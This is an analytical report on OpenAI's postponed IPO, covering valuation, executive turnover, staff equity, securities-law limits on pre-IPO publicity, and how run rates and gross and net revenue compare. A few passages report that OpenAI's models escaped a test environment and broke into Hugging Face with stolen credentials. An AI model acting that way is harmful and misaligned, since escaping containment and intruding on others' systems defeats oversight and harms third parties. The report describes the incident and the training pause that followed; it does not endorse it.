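His case against waiting assumes that raising private money would become more expensive. New private investors would question paying the March price after the company had put off testing it in public, and lenders would want fixed repayments from a business with heavy losses. If the market was poor in 2027, OpenAI would face the same choice while burning cash faster.

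Rolfes also argued more strongly that the delay itself revealed OpenAI's price. He reasoned that a company that believed investors would pay $1 trillion would have gone ahead, because the filing was complete and only the price was left to settle. This goes too far, because OpenAI had announced its draft just 17 days before the delay was reported, and the SEC had probably not yet sent its first comments. OpenAI may also have had several reasons to wait, and Altman had given his staff one that was unrelated to price.

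The note's arithmetic on the $1 trillion target is more useful, once corrected for a difference in accounting. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion, so investors in March had paid about 34 times annual revenue. At that multiple, a $1 trillion valuation required a run rate of $29 billion. At the 20.5 times that investors had paid for Anthropic, it required $49 billion, almost double OpenAI's actual run rate. But Rolfes stressed that Anthropic counted its revenue gross while OpenAI counted it net, and he suggested taking 30% off Anthropic's $47 billion to make the two comparable. That raises Anthropic's multiple to about 29, at which OpenAI would need a run rate of roughly $34 billion. On that basis, $1 trillion was a demanding but not outlandish price for 2027.

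Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* gathered other views, but they aren't entirely independent, since Morningstar owns PitchBook and also quoted Rolfes. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs at Class V Group, said going second has an advantage because a company can learn from the first one's difficulties. This assumes investors are still willing to buy when the second company lists. David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital, an OpenAI investor, called the $1 trillion valuation "probably the toughest pill to swallow right now". Morningstar reported that investors thought OpenAI could list at a lower price and still reach $1 trillion later as a public company. That would require its shares to rise after the IPO, and SpaceX's had not done so by November.

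The analysts' views on waiting depend most on how badly OpenAI needed the money, and Rolfes gave conflicting answers. He told Morningstar that the company was "under capital pressure today" and needed public markets to fund its cash burn, and he had titled an April note "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait". But in his July note he argued that nothing forced OpenAI to list, because the March funding round alone covered several years of cash burn at the 2026 rate.

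The July answer fits the projections better. OpenAI would burn $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, using $90 billion of the $122 billion. PitchBook expected it to burn another $85 billion in 2028, which would use up the remainder by about May of that year, or earlier if OpenAI also had to pay for its own data centers. On these figures, OpenAI could afford to go without an IPO in 2026, but if it also went without one in 2027, it would have to raise another large sum privately.

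## 19 August 2026: what Friar told staff

At an all-hands meeting on Wednesday 19 August 2026, eight weeks after the reports of a delay, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and that it could list sooner if growth held up. CNBC published her remarks the same day, citing two unnamed people familiar with them. Nobody has published a transcript or recording, and OpenAI did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

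Several other outlets carried the story, but they all took it from CNBC, so the evidence is two people's account of one meeting. The account is fairly good, because CNBC had whole sentences as well as figures from Friar's slides, so at least one source probably had notes or the slides. The 2027 date also fits what other news organizations had reported about her views since October 2025.

### The date, the money and Anthropic

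Friar named only a year, so a 2027 listing could come as little as four and a half months after the meeting, or more than sixteen. The reports don't give a quarter, a price or an amount to raise, or say whether the board had approved the plan. Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* that OpenAI itself had disclosed no date. Friar's words came through anonymous sources, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* is too generous in claiming that the comment "puts that timing on the record". OpenAI could change its mind without having to correct any public statement.

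"Will" was a strong word, because OpenAI does not fully control whether it goes public. The SEC has to clear the offering, and investors have to accept the price. In June the company had written only that a listing might "be a while". The most likely explanation for the firmer wording is that 2027 had changed from OpenAI's fallback to its plan.

An earlier listing, in 2026, depended on whether "our business continues to inflect", which in business jargon means that growth keeps turning sharply upward. Friar evidently thought this was already happening, since she showed slides of a fast-rising revenue run rate. But the reports give no threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had met the condition.

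OpenAI had little time left to list in 2026 anyway. To start trading by mid-December, it would have had to publish its S-1 by about 20 November, allowing 15 days' notice and ten days for the roadshow. It would also have had to add third-quarter accounts before the sale, and faster growth would not have sped up that work. Friar had reportedly worried about OpenAI's readiness to report as a public company and about its compute contracts, but faster growth helps only with the contracts. Either the work on the accounts had progressed since the spring, or the condition reflected Altman's priorities more than hers.

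In the remark that made the headlines, Friar told staff, "The IPO is not a finish line, it is a milestone, another fundraise," as quoted by Gizmodo. She added that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March "and that gives us flexibility". The March round let OpenAI choose when to list, but it did not change the reasons Friar had given in April for listing, which were that public markets were larger and borrowing would be easier. The Next Web took her to mean that the company did not need the cash from an IPO, which goes further than what she said.

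By August OpenAI had that flexibility, because most of the March funding had arrived and looked likely to last beyond 2027. Sam Lessin of the venture capital firm Slow Ventures went further than Friar and told CNBC that OpenAI "probably can stay private".

Friar also prepared staff for Anthropic to list first, saying there was a chance it would make its confidential filing public "in the coming weeks" and list in September. Allowing for 15 days' notice and a one-week roadshow, Anthropic would have had to publish the filing by about 8 September to list that month. Friar's guess was reasonable and needed no inside knowledge, because the press already expected an autumn listing and Anthropic had reportedly begun meeting potential investors, as Kanchwala noted. Anthropic listed in November.

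"That's OK, we are running our own race," Friar said. Beating Anthropic to the market had been one of OpenAI's likely motives for a 2026 listing, and waiting until 2027 meant accepting that Anthropic would go public first. OpenAI's staff had reason to mind, because Anthropic had also just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue.

### A difficult summer

In July, Altman had written that "we did not have our best last 12 months ever" and that this was "mostly my fault", according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. By the meeting, three of OpenAI's most senior business executives had left or announced they were leaving, all within six weeks.

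Fidji Simo, the second most senior executive after Altman, gave up her full-time role on 9 July. She had been on medical leave for three months with a neuroimmune condition and stayed on as a part-time adviser, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Simo had been Friar's boss, and some people had seen her as a possible successor to Altman.

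Brad Lightcap announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new". He had been OpenAI's chief financial officer from 2018 to 2022 and then its chief operating officer until April 2026, when he moved to special projects. In *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, Forlini (2026) considered his departure the most significant of the year, because he had built OpenAI's first finance, legal and sales teams, among others.

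Two days later OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, with Dali Rajic, previously president and chief operating officer of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Dresser, a former chief executive of the messaging company Slack, had held the job for eight months and had also been standing in for Lightcap and Simo. On LinkedIn she described leaving as her own "difficult decision", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Garfinkle (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission* that a Fortune colleague's sources suggested OpenAI had let her go. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Dresser with laying the commercial foundation and gave Rajic the job of building a sales organization that could grow much larger.

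Three other executives announced in April that they were leaving, and Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June after five months back at the company. OpenAI also lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who left without any announcement.

OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the turnover was not "actually that atypical" and that people noticed it only because they watched OpenAI so closely. CNBC also reported that some of OpenAI's backers saw instability. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who described a long-overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders. That explanation may fit Dresser, but it doesn't fit Simo, who was ill. Lightcap said he wanted to work on something else. None of the three publicly linked their departure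 to the listing.

The changes made a quick listing harder. A prospectus has to describe the company's executives, and large investors question them at the roadshow. Rajic would have had at most one full quarter in charge of revenue before a listing in late 2026. By mid-2027, he could answer investors' questions about results that were largely his own.

OpenAI was also dealing with a safety problem. In July it had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, the day before the all-hands, it explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.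 An unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's safety policy.

OpenAI wrote that the new security safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said that monitoring a model took roughly 20% as much computing as the model itself used.

On Tuesday OpenAI announced that it had slowed down, and on Wednesday its CFO told staff that fast growth could bring the listing forward. These messages are compatible over a few months, because OpenAI's sales that autumn depended mostly on models it had already released, but they conflict over a longer period, since delayed training means later products. OpenAI restarted the largest paused run only nine days later, on 28 August, though it continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

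In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said he expected "market pressures" to help determine how long such restraint would last. A promise to list sooner if growth holds is one such pressure, because it gives everyone who owns shares, including the staff who decide whether a model is ready, a reason to want products released on time.

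### What staff had at stake

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity. Until the recapitalization of October 2025, the equity was "profit participation units", which were claims on future profits. Since then it has been ordinary stock. At most technology companies, an employee's equity grant vests, or becomes theirs, in steps over about four years.

The US taxes stock units as wages when the employee receives the shares, so an employee of a private company could owe a large tax bill on shares that are hard to sell. Many private companies therefore hand over the shares only after an IPO or a takeover. OpenAI's public S-1 should show whether any of its staff have to wait until the IPO date for their shares.

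OpenAI has given its staff another way to sell shares through tender offers, in which a buyer offers a fixed price for a limited period. In one, SoftBank paid $210 a share, in line with a valuation of $157 billion, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI had recently relaxed its rules, after earlier offers made it harder for former employees to take part and penalized those who had gone to competitors. SoftBank later bought another $1 billion of staff shares at a valuation of $300 billion, Fortune (2025) reported.

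The sale of October 2025 was much bigger. More than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. Augment is a marketplace for private shares and was summarizing press reports, which disagreed on whether the valuation was $500 billion or about $400 billion. If its other numbers are right, the rest of the sellers also did very well:

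75 × $30 million = $2.25 billion

($6.6 billion − $2.25 billion) ÷ 525 other sellers = about $8.3 million each

The average would be a little lower if there were more than 600 sellers. Two former employees gave Forlini a similar figure, saying that many people, including some outside leadership, had made around $10 million from the buyouts.

OpenAI completed another tender offer shortly before the all-hands, this time buying the shares itself. Current and former employees sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by CTech. The purchase equaled about a quarter of the cash OpenAI had projected to burn in 2026, which supports Friar's claim that the company had money to spare. CTech saw the sale as a possible sign that OpenAI was in no rush to list.

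Many of the people listening to Friar therefore did not need an IPO to become rich, and some had just been paid. Newer employees were worse off, because the 2025 sale was open only to people who had spent at least two years at OpenAI. If the company kept that rule, someone hired in early 2025 could not have sold anything by August 2026. The tender offers were also small relative to the company, since $7 billion is about 0.8% of its $852 billion valuation.

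After an IPO, once the lock-up ended, staff could sell as many shares as they liked whenever they liked, except around financial results, when listed companies usually forbid employees to trade. With the typical 180-day lock-up, a listing in the first week of January 2027 would free their shares in early July 2027, and one at the end of December 2027 would free them in late June 2028. Counted from 19 August 2026, staff could therefore wait anywhere from ten and a half to more than 22 months.

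Staff also bear the risk that the share price will fall during the lock-up. SpaceX's shares were 6% below their IPO price five and a half months after the offering, about when a standard lock-up would be ending. An OpenAI employee who sold in August, at a valuation of $852 billion, avoided that risk but gave up any later gain. If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion, employees who kept their shares would do better than those who sold only if the share price was still above the August price when they could sell.

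Anthropic's timing also mattered to OpenAI's staff because Anthropic's employees would probably be able to sell their shares on an exchange first. The two companies hire from the same small group of researchers, and listed stock is easier to value and turn into cash than unlisted stock. Friar reassured staff that OpenAI was running its own race, but that didn't change this difference.

### Is an IPO "another fundraise"?

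Friar's phrase is accurate as a description of the cash. OpenAI would sell new shares, receive the money and keep operating, and it could sell more shares later. The IPO might not be its largest fundraise, since the March round was bigger than any IPO on record. "Not a finish line" is also sensible advice for employees who might otherwise relax or leave once the shares start trading.

The comparison does not hold after the sale. In a private round, OpenAI negotiates with investors, shows them its figures in confidence and agrees by contract what it will tell them later. If it lists, it will have duties to anyone who buys a share, for as long as the shares trade.

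To go public, a company of OpenAI's size must publish three years of audited income statements in its prospectus. In August 2026, even its existing investors wanted a clearer view of its finances, according to CNBC, and most of what the public knew about them came from leaks.

Investors who buy shares in the offering can also sue for their losses under the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus contains an important false statement or omission. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or was careless. Directors, underwriters and the executives who sign can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. An investor in a private company who feels misled usually has to rely on the contract or prove fraud, which is much harder.

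After the IPO, OpenAI would have to report its results every quarter. Its chief executive and chief financial officer would personally certify each report, and a CFO who willfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The company would also have to announce the departure of a top officer within four business days.

The biggest change for staff may be the daily share price. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March and again in the August tender offer, despite the reports of missed targets, the Hugging Face break-in and the loss of several executives. The valuation stayed the same because OpenAI and a few buyers set the price, and did so only occasionally. SpaceX's shares, by contrast, lost all their early gains within about a month. If OpenAI had been listed that summer, its valuation would have changed daily, and each piece of bad news could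 have moved it. Fortune also lists greater regulatory oversight and less influence for founders among the usual consequences of going public.

Friar knew all this from Square and Nextdoor, and she was speaking to reassure employees. The best evidence against taking the phrase literally is that in the spring she reportedly thought OpenAI was not ready for public-company reporting. The company had just completed its largest private funding round without such reporting.

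### What a company may say before it lists

US law restricts how a company can talk about its shares before an IPO, which may be why Friar's date reached the public only through a leak. The Securities Act bans any offer of shares to the public until the company has filed a registration statement. The SEC has long held that publicity can count as an offer if it stirs up interest in a coming sale, even if it mentions no price. Lawyers call this "gun-jumping". A confidential draft does not count as a filing, so the ban still applied to OpenAI on 19 August, ten weeks after it had announced its draft.

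The SEC has written several exceptions, known as safe harbors. If a company stays within one, the agency will not treat its words as an illegal offer.

Rule 135 allows a short public notice that an IPO is planned. The notice may name the company and give the type and amount of the shares, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the offering's manner and purpose. It must state that it is not an offer, and it may not name the underwriters or include growth figures or comparisons with a competitor.

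Rule 163B, which the SEC adopted in 2019, lets a company meet large institutional investors to gauge their interest before or after it files. A fund with at least $100 million invested in securities qualifies, for example, but individuals, including employees, do not, because the SEC assumes that professionals need less protection. Anthropic was reportedly holding such meetings in August. OpenAI had not yet begun them in June, according to CNBC.

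Rule 169 lets a company keep releasing the kind of factual business information it has regularly released before, such as product announcements and user numbers, if it is meant for customers or suppliers and not for investors. The rule does not cover forecasts or anything about the offering itself. Another exception, Rule 163A, covers statements made more than 30 days before the filing, but only if they don't mention the offering.

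Two technology companies ran into trouble with these restrictions in 2004. Salesforce, the business software company where Friar later worked, had already filed for its IPO when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, let a New York Times reporter follow him for a profile. After the article appeared in May, the SEC imposed a cooling-off period so that any excitement could fade before investors had to decide. Salesforce listed in late June, about six weeks after the article.

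Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave an interview to Playboy shortly before the company filed to go public in April 2004, and the magazine published it in August, just before the IPO that month. Google printed the whole interview in its prospectus, which made the company legally liable for what it said. The company warned that if a court found the interview illegal, it might have to buy back shares from investors at the original price for a year after the violation. Google disputed that it had broken the law.

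In 2005 the SEC relaxed its rules so that a company that has filed publicly can usually deal with a press interview by submitting a copy to the agency. OpenAI had not filed publicly in August 2026, so it could not have used that option.

A closer parallel to Friar's remarks is a 2011 memo to staff from Groupon's chief executive, Andrew Mason, which leaked to the press. Mason defended the discount website against its critics less than three months after it filed for an IPO. The leak revived questions about what companies may say after filing, but Groupon still listed about ten weeks later.

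Friar was also speaking to employees, and the reports don't suggest she asked anyone to buy shares. Telling staff about the company's plans is a normal part of running it, and two unnamed people, not OpenAI, are known to have passed on her remarks. Her comments don't fit neatly into a safe harbor because they combined the date of the offering with growth figures and a view of a competitor, but that doesn't make them illegal. The safe harbors describe what is certainly allowed, and a statement outside them is an offer only if it amounts to an attempt to sell. The reports mention no objection from the SEC.

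If the agency had concerns, the precedents suggest it would ask for a delay or extra disclosure in the prospectus. Neither would hurt OpenAI much if it lists in 2027, because any excitement from an August meeting would be long gone by then. Listing in the autumn of 2026 would have been riskier.

OpenAI could have published a notice under Rule 135 giving 2027 as the expected timing, so the law does not explain why it kept the date out of its public statements altogether. By giving the date only at an internal meeting, OpenAI could prepare its staff for 2027 without publicly committing to it.

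## The growth figures Friar showed, and how they compare with reported revenue

Friar told staff that OpenAI could list before 2027 if its growth held, and her slides suggested it was holding. According to PYMNTS, they showed that the revenue run rate was up 35% so far that quarter, the enterprise run rate was up 50%, and OpenAI's "AI coding and work product" had 20 million weekly active users. A day earlier, the press had reported that OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter. These figures can all be right because they cover different months and measure different things.

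### What the slides measured

The 35% compares OpenAI's run rate around 19 August with its run rate at the end of June. News reports of the slides gave no dollar amounts, but Bloomberg had reported on 13 August that the run rate was above $40 billion, roughly double the level at the end of 2025. Its sources credited coding software, subscriptions and a new advertising business, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Working backwards gives the run rate at the end of June:

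$40 billion ÷ 1.35 = $29.6 billion

Brockman had told staff that the run rate grew more than 20% in July. At 20% a month, it would have been up about 34% from the start of July to 19 August, so the slide implied that growth in August was about as fast as in July.

Some of the customers behind this growth may not stay. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, told staff on 29 July that some heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had "ended up with a very high bill" and started looking for an alternative. Customers who come to OpenAI to save money can also leave for a cheaper competitor. OpenAI had also cut the prices of two recent models, so it needed more usage to earn the same revenue.

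The reported figures also left out costs. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. The loss grew 32%, while revenue grew 18%.

The 50% rise in the enterprise run rate is part of the 35%, not an addition to it. Friar had told shareholders on 14 August that OpenAI now earned more from businesses than from consumers, months earlier than it had forecast. "We entered the year at 60-40," she said, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. If each side brought in about half of the $40 billion, the growth since June splits like this:

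Enterprise: $20 billion ÷ 1.5 = $13.3 billion at the end of June, so $6.7 billion added

Consumer: $29.6 billion − $13.3 billion = $16.3 billion at the end of June, so $3.7 billion added

Businesses therefore accounted for almost two-thirds of the growth, while the consumer side grew by about 23%. The reports don't explain how OpenAI separates the two, for example whether a freelance programmer's subscription counts as enterprise.

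Executives told the same shareholders that they could not discuss the timing of the listing because of the confidential filing. Five days later, Friar told staff that OpenAI planned to go public in 2027.

*OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that on 8 September, at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in San Francisco, Friar said enterprise revenue had grown 32% from June to July and the overall run rate 20%. These figures were more than a month old, and shareholders had already heard the same percentages in August, although The Next Web applied the 32% to business customers. They show that July was unusually strong. If the enterprise run rate rose 32% in July and a total of 50% by 19 August, it grew about 14% in the first 19 days of August, or roughly 23% a month. That is still very fast, but slower than the 32% Friar cited at the conference.

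The 20 million weekly users are the hardest figure to interpret. A weekly user is anyone who used a product at least once that week, whether or not they paid for it. The August count apparently covered both Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, so it may not be directly comparable with the 3 million weekly users OpenAI reported for Codex earlier in 2026. OpenAI had also just released an app that combines ChatGPT, Codex and a web browser, so some existing ChatGPT users may have been counted without buying anything. The figure is good evidence that people were trying these tools, but it can't be converted into revenue.

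### Why revenue grew slowly while the run rate rose fast

OpenAI earned $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. The second quarter annualizes to less than the run rate that the slides imply for the end of June:

$6.7 billion × 4 = $26.8 billion

A gap of nearly $3 billion is normal for a growing company, since revenue was presumably higher in June than in April. The gap widens with faster growth, as the third quarter shows.

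| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $22.8 billion | $24 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $26.8 billion | about $30 billion (implied) |
| Third | $10 billion | $40 billion | almost $50 billion |

The 18% and the 35% also cover different periods. The 18% is growth from the first quarter to the second, before OpenAI launched its new models in July, while the 35% covers only the seven weeks after the end of June. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had told investors that growth sped up after the July launches but gave them no numbers; the slides included some.

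According to Quartz, Friar told staff at the 29 July meeting that annualized revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. Taken literally, that would be true even if revenue had not grown, because it compares a year's revenue with a quarter's. She probably meant that July had added more to the run rate than the whole second quarter had, which fits the figures. The run rate rose from $24 billion in March to about $29.6 billion in June, an increase of $5.6 billion, and 20% growth in July would have added another $5.9 billion.

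Third-quarter revenue later confirmed the growth. It reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the increase to demand for the newer models and enterprise products.

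Friar told investors that the run rate rose about 70% over the same three months, so growth for the quarter was either 50% or 70%, depending on the measure. The two figures are consistent. A run rate that climbs steadily from about $29.4 billion to $50 billion averages roughly $40 billion, and a quarter of that is the $10 billion OpenAI reported.

Friar repeated the quarterly figure in public on 10 November. She said enterprise business had doubled from the previous quarter and consumer sales had grown 20%, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. OpenAI specified to Fortune that the enterprise run rate had doubled, according to Forlini. For the reasons above, when a run rate doubles, revenue has usually less than doubled.

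OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the company "remains far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

### Anthropic's figures and a $100 sale

The shareholders who were unhappy with OpenAI's second quarter were comparing it with Anthropic's. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue for the quarter was more than $11.5 billion, up from $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) bases these preliminary figures on documents that Bloomberg had seen. It was the first quarter in which Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, according to The Next Web, compared with about $40 billion for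 OpenAI two weeks later.

Both of Anthropic's figures are larger partly because it counts some sales differently. Both companies sell through cloud providers, which charge the customer, keep a cut and pass on the rest. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026, Axios) uses the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense, which is known as gross revenue. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, known as net revenue.

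A typical cut makes the example more concrete. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If OpenAI paid the same, and serving the customer cost either company another $50, the accounts would look like this:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
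| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, as an expense | $16 | – |
| Cost of serving the customer | $50 | $50 |
| Profit on the sale | $34 | $34 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 34% | 40% |

Profit is the same under both methods, but the gross method makes the company look bigger and less profitable for its size than the net method does. Both comply with US accounting rules, but a company can't choose freely between them, because the method depends on its role in the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, said this depends on factors such as who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

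How much does this explain? According to Reuters, about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through cloud partners. If that share still applied in July 2026, Anthropic's run rate on the net method would have been:

$65 billion − (50% × 16% × $65 billion) = $59.8 billion

The same correction lowers Anthropic's second-quarter revenue from $11.5 billion to about $10.6 billion, still nearly 60% more than OpenAI's $6.7 billion, so accounting explains little of Anthropic's lead. The 8% correction is much smaller than the 30% Rolfes suggested in July. It could be too small if partners' share of sales has risen since 2025, but if partners take a 16% cut, it can't exceed 16% even if Anthropic makes every sale through them.

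Reuters, by contrast, reported that OpenAI excludes revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's clouds. Mills's version is more likely to be right, because a company normally has to record the money it earns from a sale.

The choice of method will probably matter more by the time OpenAI lists. Friar said in November that the contract with Microsoft's Azure cloud had held OpenAI back from selling through other providers, and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful such sales could be. She expected them to help considerably in 2027.

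### How $70 billion became $50 billion

On 29 September OpenAI's run rate appeared to have jumped again. It had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios. Other outlets repeated the figure, but it did not fit what was already known:

$70 billion ÷ 1.7 = $41 billion at the end of June

OpenAI had only passed $40 billion in the middle of August, and its second-quarter revenue annualized to less than $27 billion.

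The Financial Times reported on 8 October that the run rate at the end of September was approaching $50 billion, so the $70 billion figure was wrong. The 70% growth figure was right, since dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives $29.4 billion for the end of June, almost the same as the August slides imply.

Accounts differ on where the higher figure came from. Mills wrote that it was based on information shared with investors and was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that they could compare it with Anthropic's. The Financial Times attributed the attempt to OpenAI's own investors. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an earlier event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70%. According to The Information, OpenAI did not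 dispute the $70 billion when it first appeared, although the company would have known the real number. Dina (2026) sets out most of these accounts in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

Grossing up can't easily produce a difference of $20 billion. Suppose OpenAI made every one of its sales through cloud partners, and they kept 16%:

$50 billion ÷ 0.84 = $59.5 billion

That would still be more than $10 billion short, and OpenAI makes many of its sales directly, including ChatGPT subscriptions. To reach $70 billion, the investor would have had to count sales from which OpenAI keeps much less, or nothing, most obviously Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to Azure customers. But adding those in full would hardly make the comparison with Anthropic fairer, since Anthropic keeps about 84% of its partner sales.

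A simple mistake fits the numbers better. The investor may have added Friar's 70% growth to the $40 billion reported in August, which gives $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". That would count the growth from July to mid-August twice, because the $40 billion already included it. This is a guess, as nobody has reported that it happened, but it is compatible with The Information's account.

Bloomberg reported on 9 October, the day after the correction, that OpenAI had told investors in its new funding round to expect a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of 2026. That would take growth of at least 40% in three months, and at the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion.

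### Which basis the August figures used

The $40 billion figure given to the press and shareholders in August was not on Anthropic's gross basis, but it included income that OpenAI no longer received. A person with knowledge of the figure told The Information that it counted money OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure customers. Those payments stopped around April, when the two companies revised their agreement.

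Nobody has reported how much the old Azure revenue added, though later figures suggest it was not much. At 20% monthly growth from $29.4 billion at the end of June, the run rate would have been about $38 billion on 13 August, when Bloomberg reported that it was above $40 billion. The old Azure revenue could account for the difference of $2 billion or more, but so could a few good days in August.

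The reports don't say which basis OpenAI used for the percentages on the slides. If it had counted the Azure revenue in August but not in June, the 35% would be too high. That is unlikely, because July's growth and the third quarter's 70% imply almost exactly 35% by 19 August. Friar's growth rates were probably about right, but the $40 billion slightly overstated what OpenAI was earning.

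## September to early November 2026: a 2026 listing is ruled out, with safety given as a reason

Friar had told staff that OpenAI could list before 2027 if its growth held. OpenAI was still growing fast in September, when Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for a reason other than growth.

On Friday 11 September, Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything that was happening in AI safety. When Shontell pressed him on whether 2026 was ruled out in favor of 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety, on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on how companies and governments could work together. It would list when the business was ready and the company was ready for "what the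 moment is like in society with this technology".

### From "or sooner" to "or later"

Altman's answer ruled out the "or sooner" in Friar's statement. According to Estrada, it was the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. A 2026 listing had been unlikely but still possible, because OpenAI had about ten weeks left to publish its S-1 in time to start trading by mid-December.

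Altman did not repeat the rest of Friar's statement, that OpenAI would be public in 2027. Shontell had offered him a choice of two years, and he ruled out only 2026. Shontell (2026) writes in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that the IPO "won't take place until 2027", which sounds as if it is set for that year. Estrada wrote that it could come "in 2027 or later", which is closer to what Altman said. In an interview with Vanity Fair recorded the same day, Altman also said that OpenAI was "not in a rush" to go public, according to Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*.

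Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's executives had told shareholders that the confidential filing prevented them from discussing the timing of a listing. Altman discussed it anyway, but the legal risk was probably low, because telling the public that the company will not list in 2026 does little to increase demand for its shares.

The possibility of a 2027 IPO came up again on 4 November, when an interviewer at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, asked Brockman on stage whether OpenAI would be ready to go public the next year. He answered, roughly, "I think so", translated back into English from 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters report. He also called the first half of 2026 very tough for the company, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

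Being ready in 2027 is a weaker claim than Friar's, since a company that is ready can still wait. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that OpenAI was negotiating another private round at the time, partly to strengthen its finances in case the 2027 listing slipped. Between August and November, OpenAI's leaders said first that it would list in 2027, then that it would not list in 2026, and finally that it expected to be ready in 2027. All three statements are compatible with a 2027 listing, but Friar was the only one who promised it.

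### What Altman could have had in mind

The most serious event was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

After its two-week pause in training in August, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind much of the concern, at the beginning of September.

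On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. His post set off a week of public alarm. That week Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites.

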